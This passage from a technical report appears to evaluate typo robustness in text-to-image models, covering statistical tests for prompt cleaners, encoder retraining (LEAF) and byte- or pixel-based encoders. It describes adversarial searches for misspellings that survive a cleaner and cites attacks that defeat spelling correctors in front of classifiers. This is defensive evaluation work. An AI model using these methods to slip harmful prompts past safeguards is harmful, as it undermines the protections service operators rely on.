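The published results don't fit this formula if "log" means the natural logarithm. Even if every error is harmless, ε must fall to 0.2 before the lower limit can reach 0.8. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.2003 after 145 errors and 0.1996 after 146, so a pass needs at least 146. Yet *ProTIP* reports a pass that took 78 and gives a range of 70 to 100 for another example. A lower confidence level can't explain the difference, because the formula would still require 103 errors with σ set to 1, which means no confidence at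 all.

The probable cause is the base of the logarithm. The appendix of *ProTIP* differentiates the formula as if the logarithms were to base 10. In the original bound, the risk on one side is 12e^(−1.8b), where b is the adjustable part of the margin. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) gives the two-sided risk as 24e^(−1.8b). Setting this equal to σ and solving for b gives ln(24/σ) / 1.8, with a natural logarithm. Using base 10 instead makes the margin about a third too small and lowers the minimum from 146 errors to 62, making a pass after 78 possible.

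| Errors tested | Hoeffding, n fixed in advance | Adaptive, natural logarithm | Adaptive, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.337 | 0.222 |
| 78 | 0.154 | 0.271 | 0.179 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.240 | 0.158 |
| 200 | 0.096 | 0.171 | 0.113 |
| 400 | 0.068 | 0.122 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.051 |

The README for *ProTIP*'s code lists example settings, including σ = 0.3 and a maximum of 800 errors, but not the calculation of the margin. The explanation therefore remains a strong suspicion, and anyone who uses the software should check which logarithm it calls. The verdicts may still be right, since the researchers' estimates agreed reasonably well with results from 1,000 errors per prompt. But the stated confidence levels don't follow from the theorem at such small sample sizes.

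For most developers, it is simpler to fix the number of errors in advance. Stopping early also saves little when the true share is close to the target. If 87% of errors turn out harmless, showing that R is above 0.8 takes about 380 errors with Hoeffding's inequality and about 1,230 with the adaptive bound. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) describe a newer bound that also allows stopping at any time and improves on Hoeffding-type bounds, so it would be a better choice for a test that has to stop early.

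Testing a hundred errors in one prompt also doesn't show how well a cleaner works on other prompts. *ProTIP* verifies each prompt separately, which makes sense for a fixed caption that a company will use thousands of times. To judge a cleaner for a whole product, it is better to put one error into each of several hundred different prompts.

Two cleaners are easiest to compare on the same misspelled prompts, because the developer can then ignore the prompts on which both cleaners do equally well. Suppose cleaner A succeeds on 20 prompts where B fails, and B succeeds on 8 where A fails. If the cleaners were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

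### Errors chosen to get past the cleaner

Random errors show how the cleaner copes with ordinary users. An attacker, or a developer looking for weak points, will search for errors that survive it. If g is the cleaner, the search by Gao and colleagues becomes

maximise D(p(x | g(c′)), p(x | c)), subject to d(c, c′) ≤ ε

where ε is again the largest permitted change to the text. The only difference is that g(c′) replaces c′. A list of harmful errors collected without the cleaner isn't a substitute for this search. The cleaner may repair most of that list, while a new search could find real-word errors that it ignores or unusual names that it turns into something else.

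No one seems to have published such a search for a spelling corrector and an image model. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a neural corrector in front of a BERT model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model's accuracy fell from 90.3% on clean text to 45.8% when an attacker could change one well-chosen character. The corrector raised it to 75%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. It did better than ordinary spell-checkers and better than training the classifier on misspelled text.

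Pruthi and colleagues also measured a corrector's sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs it produces for the possible misspellings of one word. Suppose one corrector turns the variants of "ball" into "ball", "bell", "bull" and "bald", while another returns either "ball" or the text as typed. The first gives an attacker more wrong words to choose from, even if both are equally accurate on random misspellings. A developer can measure sensitivity without generating any images.

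A stronger attack can undo much of the benefit. In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues let the attacker make one edit to every word of a text. A BERT model that received the text after typo correction averaged 35.3% accuracy over six language tasks, even though the attack was a simple greedy search. Pruthi and colleagues used a different task, so the attack alone doesn't explain the gap between 75% and 35.3%. But a corrector that copes with one chosen error may still fail against many.

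Jones and colleagues propose a defence that gives a guaranteed accuracy against every combination of typos the attack allows, including those a greedy search would miss. They group words that typos can turn into one another and give the classifier a single code for each group, so most typos no longer change its input. BERT's guaranteed accuracy with this defence averaged 71.3%.

The method suits classifiers, which can often do without the exact word, but an image model needs it. If "ball", "bell", "bill" and "bull" were in one group, typos that turned one into another would not affect the model, but the prompt would no longer specify which of the four to draw. Image models also have no single right answer that an attacker has to change, so the accuracy figures don't translate into an expected number of spoiled pictures. The test procedure still applies to image models. Testers can run the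 attack against the complete system, with the cleaner switched on, and vary how many words the attack may alter.

For single typos, a developer can do this with less computation than Gao and colleagues used. A four-letter word has at most 233 different one-edit misspellings, so a program can generate all of them for each important word, run them through the cleaner in context and discard those it restores to the original word. Only the remaining misspellings need to be tested by generating images. The program can start with those that move the text encoder's vector furthest, but the size of the shift is only a rough guide to the damage, so the sample should include some of the others too. The same procedure can test look-alike characters and sound-alike words.

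This covers every one-edit typo in the chosen words, but not combinations of errors or added strings such as the one beginning with "E$9" in the attack by Zhuang and colleagues. A service that expects deliberate attacks also needs to search for those.

### A short acceptance test

The last step is to set the requirements before looking at the results. This table gives example requirements for a cleaner that changes prompts automatically.

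| Test set | Prompts | What counts | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| untouched prompts | 300 | the cleaner changes the text | at most 8 (shows a rate under 5%) |
| random typos | 300 | restored text, or pictures that pass the limit L | at least 252 (shows more than 80%) |
| glyph errors, homoglyphs and invisible characters | 300 | the same | at least 252 |
| phonetic misspellings | 300 | the same | at least 252 |
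| real-word errors | 300 | the same | at least 165 (shows more than half) |
| chosen errors | 30 | at least one surviving error spoils the pictures | clearly fewer prompts than without the cleaner |

The figures in brackets are exact binomial limits at 95% confidence. They apply to prompts and errors like those in the test, so the typos should resemble what users type, and the untouched prompts should include names, invented words, lettering, weighting syntax and other languages. The requirement is lower for real-word errors because a cleaner that catches more of them usually also changes more correct words.

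The limit for untouched prompts is stricter than it looks. A cleaner that alters only 0.3% of correct words will change about 7.5% of 26-word prompts, or 22 out of 300, and fail. If some changes are harmless, such as "colour" to "color", the developer can compare pictures made from the original and changed prompts and count only the prompts that got worse. If a product needs a damage rate below 1%, there must be no damaged prompts in a test set of 300.

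Smaller sets would make the test unreliable for good cleaners. With 100 prompts per family, a cleaner would need at least 87 successes to show a success rate above 80%. A cleaner with a true success rate of 90% would get fewer than 87 about 12% of the time in each family. With 300 prompts, it would almost never fail by chance. The larger sets add little work, because prompts that the cleaner restores exactly need no pictures.

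A developer can still use a cleaner that fails on one family of prompts. If it passes on typos and untouched prompts but fails on real-word errors, the developer can keep the automatic corrections for non-words and offer the others as suggestions. The next test should use new prompts, because a cleaner adjusted until it passes on the old ones may still fail on others.

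## Cleaning the prompt or retraining the text encoder

Someone who has an image model's weights can retrain the text encoder instead of cleaning the prompt. The retrained encoder should give "a red balll" nearly the same vector as "a red ball", so that the typo hardly affects the rest of the model. Struppek and colleagues did this for five homoglyphs. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the idea to typos in general, and its tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL are the main evidence on how retraining affects the generated images.

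### Training an encoder to ignore typos

The method, called LEAF, keeps the original encoder E fixed and trains a copy, E′, to minimise

Σ max ‖E(c) − E′(c′)‖², where d(c, c′) ≤ 1

Here c is a correct caption, c′ is a version of it with at most one edit, and the maximum is over all such versions. Homoglyph unlearning used a fixed list of replacements. LEAF instead looks for an edit that does a lot of damage to each caption:

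1. Pick 50 random places in the caption. A place is either a character or a gap between characters, so the 42 characters of "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" offer 85 places.
2. Put a space in each of these places in turn, and keep the place where it moves the caption's vector furthest from the original.
3. Try 50 random characters in that place and keep the worst one.

Training then adjusts E′ so that the altered caption's vector moves closer to E's vector for the correct one.

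A further rule stops the attack from creating new English words. In the published pseudocode, an edit is valid only if it reduces the number of English words in the caption, so "ball" can become "bxll" but not "bell".

These choices determine which errors the encoder learns to ignore. Training covers single inserted or replaced characters, as in "skky". A swap such as "rde" takes two edits, so training excludes it, along with many phonetic spellings. A digit that resembles a letter can turn up by chance, but the published examples contain no accents or homoglyphs. The word rule deliberately excludes real-word errors such as "read". It also seems to exclude misspelled names, because changing a letter in "Giger" doesn't reduce the number of English words.

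The researchers trained each encoder on 80,000 captions for 30 rounds, using one A100 graphics processor. On a small version of CLIP, finding the edits took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 captions. At that speed, the search alone would take about 17 hours over the 18,750 batches of a full training run, and longer for larger encoders. A more thorough attack took 118 seconds per batch, so the same run would take almost 26 days. After one round of training, encoders trained against either attack were almost equally robust.

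### Results for text and pictures

The researchers first tested the encoders on news articles. CLIP can identify an article's topic by comparing its vector with those of pictures representing the topics. One chosen edit lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7% for the CLIP model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. The retrained encoder scored 73.9% on clean text and 60.1% under attack, recovering about half of the loss.

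The gains for pictures were smaller. The researchers put the retrained encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and changed nothing else. They then searched for the edits that moved each caption's vector furthest, again without creating new English words. To make the comparison fair, they ran the search separately for the original and retrained encoders. The table gives the average CLIP scores, measured against the correct captions.

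| Model | Captions | Encoder | No error | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | MS-COCO | original | 31.50 | 27.53 | 22.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | MS-COCO | retrained | 31.00 | 27.96 | 25.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flickr30k | original | 33.27 | 30.72 | 27.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flickr30k | retrained | 32.63 | 30.37 | 28.43 |
| SDXL | MS-COCO | original | 31.90 | 28.33 | 24.65 |
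| SDXL | MS-COCO | retrained | 31.80 | 29.37 | 27.14 |
| SDXL | Flickr30k | original | 33.85 | 31.24 | 28.30 |
| SDXL | Flickr30k | retrained | 33.82 | 31.63 | 29.83 |

Retraining recovered between 13% and 34% of the lost score with two edits. With one edit, it recovered at most 29%, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did slightly worse on the Flickr30k captions than before retraining.

When captions contained two edits, the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a footballer instead of a bear in one case, and a lizard instead of a woman on skis in another. The retrained version stayed closer to the captions. The original model triggered its filter for explicit images in 2.16% of cases with edited captions, compared with 0.64% with correct ones. Retraining lowered the rate for edited captions to 0.62%, so fewer users would have an innocent picture blocked because of a typo.

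Retraining improved the vectors much more than the pictures. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two edits, the cosine similarity between the misspelled and the correct caption rose from 0.33 to 0.73 on MS-COCO, closing about 60% of the gap to 1, but the CLIP score recovered only 27% of its loss. This is possibly because the training compares a single vector for the whole caption, while Stable Diffusion generates each region of the picture from the vectors of the individual tokens.

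On MS-COCO, retraining the text encoder lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by half a point on correct captions and raised it by 0.43 points on captions with one chosen edit. Retraining would therefore raise the average score only if more than 54% of prompts contained such an error. For SDXL, the threshold is about 9%. *PromptSet* estimated that about one in eight language-model prompts contained errors, which is above the SDXL threshold but far below the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary typos also do less damage than chosen ones, so retraining has less to recover, which would probably raise both thresholds.

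The comparison included SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to avoid explicit content, but no spelling corrector. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing between cleaning the prompt and retraining the encoder. Some of the published errors, such as "neople" and "basebill", look easy for a corrector to fix completely.

### "Ball", "bell" and the limits of insensitivity

The researchers added the word rule because an unrestricted attack turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". The image model correctly drew what the new words described, so the encoder had not failed. Training an encoder to ignore such edits would teach it to treat "bear" and "beer" as having the same meaning.

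To see why, suppose the training captions include "a red bell" as a correct caption and also as a misspelling of "a red ball", equally often. The encoder can give the text only one vector, v, and training tries to minimise

‖v − E(bell)‖² + ‖v − E(ball)‖²

The best v is the midpoint between the two originals. If "bell" were a misspelling of "ball" three times out of four, the best v would lie three quarters of the way to "ball". Either way, someone who correctly types "bell" gets a vector partway to "ball". When Matsuhira and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion such midpoints between two prompts, it often drew both things.

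*Robustness in Both Domains* measured this kind of damage. Without the word rule, CLIP's accuracy at recognising the objects in ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, and to 53.3% when the training attack could make two edits. With the rule, it fell only to 72.6% and 70.5% respectively. The vectors for ten object names also moved closer together as the unrestricted training attack grew stronger. Dropping the rule did raise accuracy on attacked news articles, but only by about three points at one edit.

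The word rule protects "bell" itself, but it can't remove the conflict over misspellings that both words share. Changing one letter turns either "ball" or "bell" into "bxll", and training asks the encoder to place "a red bxll" close to both originals. If it gets within a distance δ of each, then by the triangle inequality

‖E(ball) − E(bell)‖ ≤ 2δ

The original encoder is fixed, so more training can't reduce δ below half the distance between its vectors for the two prompts. A spelling corrector has the same problem with an ambiguous typo, but it can let the user choose the intended word, while an encoder has to output a single vector.

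An encoder that treats "DONUTZ" and "DONUTS" alike because they differ by one letter may lose the spelling the user wanted on a sign. A cleaning step can skip text in quotation marks, but retraining changes how the encoder handles the whole prompt. No one seems to have tested whether LEAF makes lettering in generated images worse.

Some evidence suggests that the retrained encoders keep most distinctions between ordinary words. The researchers tried to reconstruct 100 captions from their vectors. With the CLIP model related to Stable Diffusion 1.5, they recovered 46.4% of the words after retraining, compared with 34.4% before. This shows that the search for the words became easier, not necessarily that the vectors hold more information, but it is evidence against a general loss of meaning.

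### Why some encoders cope better than others

A subword encoder such as CLIP or T5 receives token numbers rather than letters, so it can learn that "develoment" means "development" only from examples. Web text contains plenty of misspellings, and *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* lists them among the possible sources of such models' spelling knowledge. Common typos should therefore do less harm than rare ones, because they appear in the training text in the same contexts as the correct word.

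Larger language models also spell better. In that paper's spelling tests, the largest T5 encoder spelled 66% of the most common words correctly. Google's PaLM scored between 62% and 84% with 8 billion parameters, and more than 99% in every frequency group with 540 billion. Gemma-2-2B, which Lumina-Image 2.0 uses, has about 2 billion, though the tests date from 2022 and newer models learn more at a given size. Spelling a word also differs from recognising it when someone else has misspelled it. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an image model copes with typos just because its encoder is a language model.

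A byte-level encoder receives every letter separately, so the typo in "balll" adds one byte and leaves the rest of the word intact. To test such encoders in image models, the researchers trained several small models that differed only in the encoder. One used T5, another used ByT5, its byte-level relative, and a third combined T5 with a small ByT5, which made the encoder only 4.8% larger.

ByT5 improved lettering considerably, but the pictures matched the prompts less closely. Human raters preferred the T5 model on 60% of the DrawBench prompts. The ByT5 models more often left out an object or gave it its usual colour instead of the requested one, so "a blue banana" might come out yellow. The combined model had no clear disadvantage. The researchers suspect that ByT5 had seen too little English or needed a different guidance setting, so reading bytes may not be the cause. They tested lettering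 and general prompts, and only one of DrawBench's 11 categories contains misspellings, so the overall preference is weak evidence of how the models handle typos.

Pixel-based language models read text as an image. A Greek Α and a Latin A would look nearly identical to them in most fonts, which should make them robust to homoglyphs. *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, from October 2026, tested only ordinary typos in text classification. PIXEL lost a much smaller share of its accuracy than BERT, but the absolute figures are less impressive.

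| Model | Reads | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, 40% typos | Inference, clean | Inference, 40% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | tokens | 92.3% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | tokens | 93.9% | 86.1% | 83.2% | 67.2% |
| PIXEL | rendered text | 85.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 57.8% |

In the inference task, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. PIXEL overtook BERT only on film reviews, and only at the highest typo rate. RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but was trained on much more text, stayed ahead of PIXEL everywhere. Developers choosing an encoder may therefore gain more from good training on ordinary tokens than from an unusual way of reading text.

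PIXEL was also harder to train. Nine out of ten runs succeeded at one learning rate and none did at a slightly higher one, while BERT succeeded every time. The study did not involve image generation, and an image model would have to learn from scratch to use the new encoder's vectors.

### Choosing between the two

| | Cleaning the prompt | Retraining the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Access | works with any model that accepts text | needs the weights of every text encoder |
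| Cost | some work for every prompt, little for a dictionary and more for a language model | hours of training per encoder, then nothing extra per prompt |
| Other languages and scripts | needs rules and a dictionary for each language | needs training text and a word rule for each language |
| New kinds of error | often a new rule or table entry | usually more training |
| Visibility | can show and undo each change | changes vectors that the user can't see |
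| Confusion between words | may replace a correct word | may move the vectors of different words together |

Many developers use a commercial service and cannot change its text encoder, so they can only clean the prompt. The cost of retraining is less of an obstacle for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, because the researchers have published their retrained encoders and anyone can install them. In newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, retraining the CLIP encoder would be only a partial fix, because the T5 encoder, which has not been retrained, would also receive the typo.

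The published LEAF encoders probably don't help much with languages other than English. A Russian prompt contains no English words, so no edit to it could satisfy the rule in the pseudocode. A multilingual encoder would reduce the bias from homoglyphs, but it wouldn't necessarily be robust to typos.

Robustness carries over to some errors outside the training set. The LEAF encoders were trained on single edits but still scored higher than the originals on prompts with three or four. On MS-COCO with four edits, SDXL scored 22.45 with LEAF and 19.07 without it. But both scores are so far below the 31.90 for correct captions that many of the pictures must have been wrong.

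The strongest case for retraining comes from deliberate attacks. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) put the neural corrector by Pruthi and colleagues in front of a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Their attack still succeeded every time. Earlier tests of that corrector were easier because attacks could use only lower-case letters and could not change the first or last letter of a word, or any word shorter than four letters. Even a typo like "rde" breaks two of these rules. Under these rules the attack succeeded 70% of the time, and dropping only the lower-case rule raised this to 99%.

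Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained BERT on attacked reviews, which cut the success rate of a one-edit attack from 64% to 20%. They conclude that training is more promising, but the two experiments allowed different numbers of edits, so they don't show how much better training is. Both defences also lowered accuracy on clean reviews, from 92.4% to 88.5% with the corrector and to 87.2% with training.

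The result is mainly a reason not to rely on a spelling corrector alone to clean prompts. The corrector's worst weakness was unexpected characters. A character check before it might have removed many of them, but the experiment didn't include one.

For ordinary users, cleaning is the better place to start. A correct repair gives the encoder the right tokens, while LEAF recovered at most about a third of the lost CLIP score. When a cleaner makes a mistake, the developer can find it in a log and add the word to a list. A retrained encoder's mistakes can't be traced this way, and correcting them takes another training run.

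### Using both

A developer could clean the prompt first and then pass it to a retrained encoder, which would handle misspellings that the cleaner left alone because it was unsure of the right word. The encoder would do little for "read ball" or a misspelled artist's name, because LEAF's training excludes the first kind of error and apparently the second.

No one seems to have tested this combination on an image model. *Robustness in Both Domains* didn't test a corrector, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues report the two defences separately. A rough calculation suggests the extra benefit would be modest. If a cleaner fully repairs 80 of 100 equally harmful typos and the encoder recovers 30% of the damage from the other 20, total recovery rises from 80% to 86%. The drawback is that retraining slightly changes the vector for every correct prompt.

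Testing prompt cleaning and encoder retraining together requires four versions of the system: the original encoder with and without the cleaner, and the retrained encoder with and without it. Each version needs to generate images from the same set of correctly spelled and misspelled prompts, because the encoder affects the images from both.

Training the encoder on the cleaner's output could teach it to compensate for the cleaner's mistakes, but the training should use only the misspellings that the cleaner leaves as non-words. Including mistakes that are real words would bring back the problem with "ball" and "bell". If the cleaner sometimes changes "Giger" to "tiger", the encoder would learn to move "tiger" towards Giger, and people who want a tiger would get a worse picture.
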